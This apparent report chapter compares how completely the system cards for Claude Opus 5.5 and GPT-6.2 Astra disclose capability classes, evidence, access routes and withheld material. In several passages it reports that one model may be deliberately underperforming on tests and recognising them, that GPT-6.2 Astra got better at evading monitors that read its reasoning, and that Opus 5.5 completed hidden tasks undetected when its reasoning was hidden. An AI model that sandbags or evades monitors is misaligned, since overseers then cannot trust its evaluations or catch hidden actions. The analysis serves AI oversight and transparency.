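None of these laws requires a company to fill in all five fields of the disclosure, but companies already publish much of what belongs in them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight weeks apart in autumn 2026, show how much a reader can find.

The entries in the table come from short documents, because few readers will work through a full system card. For Opus 5.5, these are the opening summary of Anthropic's card, the model's entry on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (a web page that condenses each card), and METR's account of its tests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they are the opening pages of OpenAI's card, OpenAI's launch announcement (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and SecureBio's summary of its tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decisions on its thresholds, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2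 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several biology tests.

"Stated" means that a document gives the information outright, and "inferable" means that a reader can work it out. "Absent" means that the short document doesn't include it, though a later chapter of the card might.

| Entry | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: name and date | Stated in Anthropic's card: September 22, 2026 | Stated in OpenAI's card: November 17, 2026 |
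| Identity: snapshot | Absent from Anthropic's Hub entry | Absent from SecureBio's summary, which mentions one checkpoint without naming it |
| Capability class: biology | Stated in Anthropic's card: treated as CB-1, but not CB-2 | Stated in the card, which Mowshowitz quotes: High |
| Capability class: hacking | Absent from the summary of Anthropic's card, which only compares the model with other Claude models | Stated in the card, which Mowshowitz quotes: Critical |
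| Capability class: AI research | Stated in Anthropic's Hub entry: below the threshold | Stated in the card, which Mowshowitz quotes: High |
| Access surface | Inferable from Anthropic's Hub entry: the public app and the developer interface | Stated in OpenAI's announcement: ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface |
| Evidence status: biology | Inferable from Anthropic's Hub entry: seen only by the developer | Stated by SecureBio: outsiders tested the model and published a technical report |
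| Evidence status: hacking | Inferable from Anthropic's card: seen only by the developer | Absent from the decision that Mowshowitz quotes |
| Evidence status: AI research | Stated by METR: outsiders tested the model but did not check the threshold | Absent from the decision that Mowshowitz quotes |
| Held-back material | Inferable from Anthropic's Hub entry: expert sessions and an internal engineering test | Inferable from Turner: unpublished laboratory results |

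Ten of the 20 entries are stated, five are inferable and five are absent. GPT-6.2 Astra has six stated entries and Opus 5.5 has four. The count measures how easily a reader can find an answer, not whether the answer is right.

### Names and snapshots

Both companies give a name and a date, but none of the short documents identifies the snapshot that was tested. Anthropic writes that it tested "the underlying model" without the extra safeguards in its products, which describes the setup but not the version. SecureBio used a single checkpoint, but customers couldn't tell from its summary whether they had the same one.

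The name "GPT-6.2" is also ambiguous by itself because OpenAI's card covers both Astra and Sol, a more efficient model for everyday work. Only Astra reaches the High class for AI research.

In its card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. If the GPT-6.2 card follows the same practice, a reader can't be sure which version of GPT-6 Astra it uses for comparison. OpenAI also revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first four weeks, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. An identity entry should therefore give the version of the card as well as the version of the model.

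Developers could print a short label beside each of their scores to describe the test setup, like the one from Artificial Analysis, an outside tester. The firm's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* labels the setup "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". "Default Fallback" suggests that another model answers some requests, so the score of 58 on the firm's general index may describe two models working together. The effort setting matters too, because the model produced 260 million tokens during the tests, about three times the median.

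### Classes that don't match

The two biology classes are the most alike, because both cover helping people with basic training make known weapons. But Anthropic's entry mixes a finding with a precaution. On the Hub, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it "conservatively treated" as reaching CB-1. The disclosure would record the finding as "not ruled out" and the response as CB-1 safeguards.

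OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in hacking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that this rating meant the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic reports its hacking results separately from the tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy and does not assign Opus 5.5 a class in its summary. It writes that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

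Claude models had already found unknown software flaws and exploited some of them, so Anthropic must mean something narrower by "novel". Unless it defines the word, readers can't tell whether Opus 5.5 would be Critical under OpenAI's wording, so they can't conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is far more dangerous.

GPT-6.2 Astra reaches OpenAI's threshold for AI research and Opus 5.5 doesn't reach Anthropic's, but the thresholds are very different. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined High as an effect like giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires a model that could replace its research staff, or a doubling in the pace of progress. A model could easily meet OpenAI's threshold and fall well short of Anthropic's. The two models are only a point apart on Anthropic's capability index.

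Even the index score needs to be accompanied by its date and test setup. Anthropic's October Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists Opus 5.5 at 169.12, but its December charts show Opus 5.5 at 177.4. Anthropic may have used a stronger setup or recalculated the scale, so both figures could be correct. But someone who compared one model's October score with another's December score could find an eight-point gap that didn't exist.

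### Routes to the models

Anthropic's Hub entry for Opus 5, which came out in July, lists six places where people can use the model. The entry for Opus 5.5 drops both that list and the knowledge cutoff date. Readers can infer two of the access routes because Anthropic reports separate test results for its app and its developer interface. Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiding the others, since its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has a section on availability.

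OpenAI names three routes to GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is harder to find out who can use the model's full hacking ability. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then extend it to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The same rules may apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, but that plan was for a different model.

Staff use is a separate route. OpenAI's card has a section on it, which Mowshowitz summarizes as describing various controls similar to those on outside use. That description wouldn't answer most of Charnock and colleagues' 15 questions.

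### Evidence on biology

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. It turned off the product safeguards and ran automated tests and sessions with experts. According to Anthropic, the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users missed when they lacked expertise in the area.

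The short documents don't name an outside reviewer for this verdict, so its label would be "seen only by the developer". Besides METR, Anthropic mentions a second outside tester, Frontier Design. If Frontier Design reviewed the biology evidence, the label should change.

The summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't repeat the uncertainty that Anthropic attached to its verdict on Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5.5 verdict depends heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so any doubt about the older model should carry over.

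A later card helps a little. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes graders' estimates that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would have taken 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well, and Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what number would have changed the decision. Without that number, readers can see that the models are improving but can't tell how close Opus 5.5 came to CB-2.

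Other biologists would struggle to check the verdict because Opus 5.5's safeguards restrict the kind of research biology they would need to test. They would need a version that ordinary customers can't get.

The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra is better documented. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on November 6, and SecureBio finished its report on November 13, four days before the release. It tested a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards as well as variants with full production safeguards, so its results cover both what the model can do and what customers can get it to do. It found mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio's technical report gives the methods and limitations, so other experts can look for mistakes.

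SecureBio doesn't assess in its summary whether OpenAI chose the right class. If the model were too weak for High, the main harm would be unnecessary safeguards. Classifying it as High also implies that it falls short of Critical, and an error there would be riskier. Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the model belongs in Critical but isn't confident, partly because it might be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

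### Evidence on hacking

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card. Unlike Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 is sold to the general public, so the case for selling it depends more on its safeguards than on any limit to its ability.

Anthropic considers those safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's and has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It has also set a wider safety margin for now, while it tries to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. With the product safeguards off, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. Both figures come from Anthropic's Hub entry for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, where few people researching Opus 5.5 would look.

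Anthropic used its own tests for the comparison, and the summary gives no snapshot or margin of error. An outside firm could repeat some of the public benchmarks to check whether the scores were too low. A weakness in the filters would be harder to spot, and the public might learn of it only after an attack.

OpenAI's Critical class is a claim that the model has an ability, so a demonstration could confirm it. The card's contents list separates the tests behind the Critical decision from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results mattered. In the decision itself, OpenAI doesn't name the snapshot or any outside tester, or give a margin.

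The missing margin matters because Critical is OpenAI's highest class, so if the next model were twice as dangerous, it would still be classed as Critical. GPT-6 Astra had already reached that class in September. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as calling GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol its most capable released models for cybersecurity, but all three models now have the same label.

OpenAI also disclosed that both new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz welcomed the plain reporting but thought the adjustment had only partly fixed the problem. A reader would need to know whether each safeguard test came before or after the adjustment.

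### Evidence on AI research

Anthropic gives the clearest margin in the exercise here. It reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test it built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and it thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would score 85%. Outsiders can't see the problems or check the 85% figure, but they can track the gap from one model to the next. The unreleased Model 2 had already scored higher in August on what appears to be the same test, so Anthropic's strongest model may have been closer to 85% than Opus 5.5 was.

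METR tested Opus 5.5 through the developer interface on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR also considered whether AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's research during the model's development. METR was unpaid and drafted its own summary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final version.

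Anthropic accurately describes METR's findings as "consistent with" its own assessment. But METR called its work preliminary, and labeling the threshold claim "confidentially reviewed" would overstate what METR did.

The claim also became outdated quickly. On September 22, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Six weeks later, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, largely because of AI. Both statements could be true, since the later one covered more evidence and a later period. But a reader who found only the September card in December would miss the later estimate. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either.

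OpenAI made the opposite decision about its own threshold, and Mowshowitz praised it for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. In the decision he quotes, OpenAI names no outside tester and doesn't state how far the model is from Critical. OpenAI did report that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. That makes a low score on a research test weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the developer is less likely to notice if the model isn't trying.

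### What the companies withhold

The short documents don't include a log of withheld items, so readers have to work out what is missing. For Opus 5.5, the missing items include the records of the expert sessions and the problems in the engineering test. Anthropic's verdict that misalignment risk is low also rests on its August risk report, which has redactions and predates the model's release.

Some information is public but easy to miss. In the Opus 5.5 entry on the Hub, Anthropic writes that monitors almost always caught the model carrying out a hidden task when they could read its reasoning. Only the Haiku 5.5 entry includes the result that Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test when its reasoning was hidden. The first result may be more relevant, since Anthropic's monitors do read the reasoning in practice, but someone who reads only the Opus 5.5 entry would miss the less reassuring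 one.

OpenAI has a better reason to keep its internal Bio-Probe test secret, and that reason should expire. According to the card, as quoted by Turner, the test uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Once the academics publish, OpenAI could release the questions and let others check its scoring, though the questions would then be less useful for testing newer models. With only 21 experiments, a few surprising results could change the score considerably, so the log should include the sample size.

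It is harder to decide what to disclose about another biology test. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The organisms stand in for more dangerous ones, and some of the methods might work on those too. OpenAI could publish the tasks and the scores while keeping the steps the model took private.

### System cards as trading cards

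In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues at Free Systems did a similar exercise on a larger scale when they tried to fit the most useful parts of each model's documents onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. The documents they collected totaled about 476,000 words, and the system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words each.

The Free Systems card for GPT-6 Astra gives the model a capability score of 99 and tags it for reasoning, mathematics and work as an agent. It lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, and records that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. Including this weakness is useful because a company's launch announcement might leave it out.

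Campsie and colleagues found that the documents had too little in common. Some companies report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Companies also introduce their own tests, sometimes for good reasons, but this leaves few results that readers can compare directly. When a company replaces a benchmark that has become too easy, readers can no longer use it to compare old models with new ones. Broader claims, such as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model", are even harder to compare. There was little to summarize for xAI until Grok 4.6, which Campsie and colleagues describe as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

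The set has no card for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Its short format can also mislead. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate cards, so a reader could easily mistake one set of weights for two models. An overall score of 99 leaves almost no room for improvement, and a single number can't show that GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical in hacking.

### Completing the missing entries

The identity and access fields would be the easiest for the companies to fill in. Their staff know which snapshots they tested, and Anthropic published a list of routes for Opus 5 only two months before omitting one for Opus 5.5. With little more effort, the companies could add the threshold text, a date and a short label for the setup to each capability class.

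The disclosure for hacking needs more work. Anthropic would have to choose a class for it, and OpenAI would have to distinguish between models that have all reached its highest class. One way is to report how often a model succeeds against well-defended systems, which would help readers without showing attackers how to break in.

Evidence labels require cooperation from outsiders. METR and SecureBio already publish most of what a label should contain, including what they tested and when or for how long. A developer could copy those details into the disclosure if it also copied the limits on what the outsiders examined. The log of withheld items would be new for both developers, but they could start with the few items behind each main verdict.

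The public still couldn't check Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons, because the expert sessions behind it are too dangerous to publish. That entry would need a confidential review.
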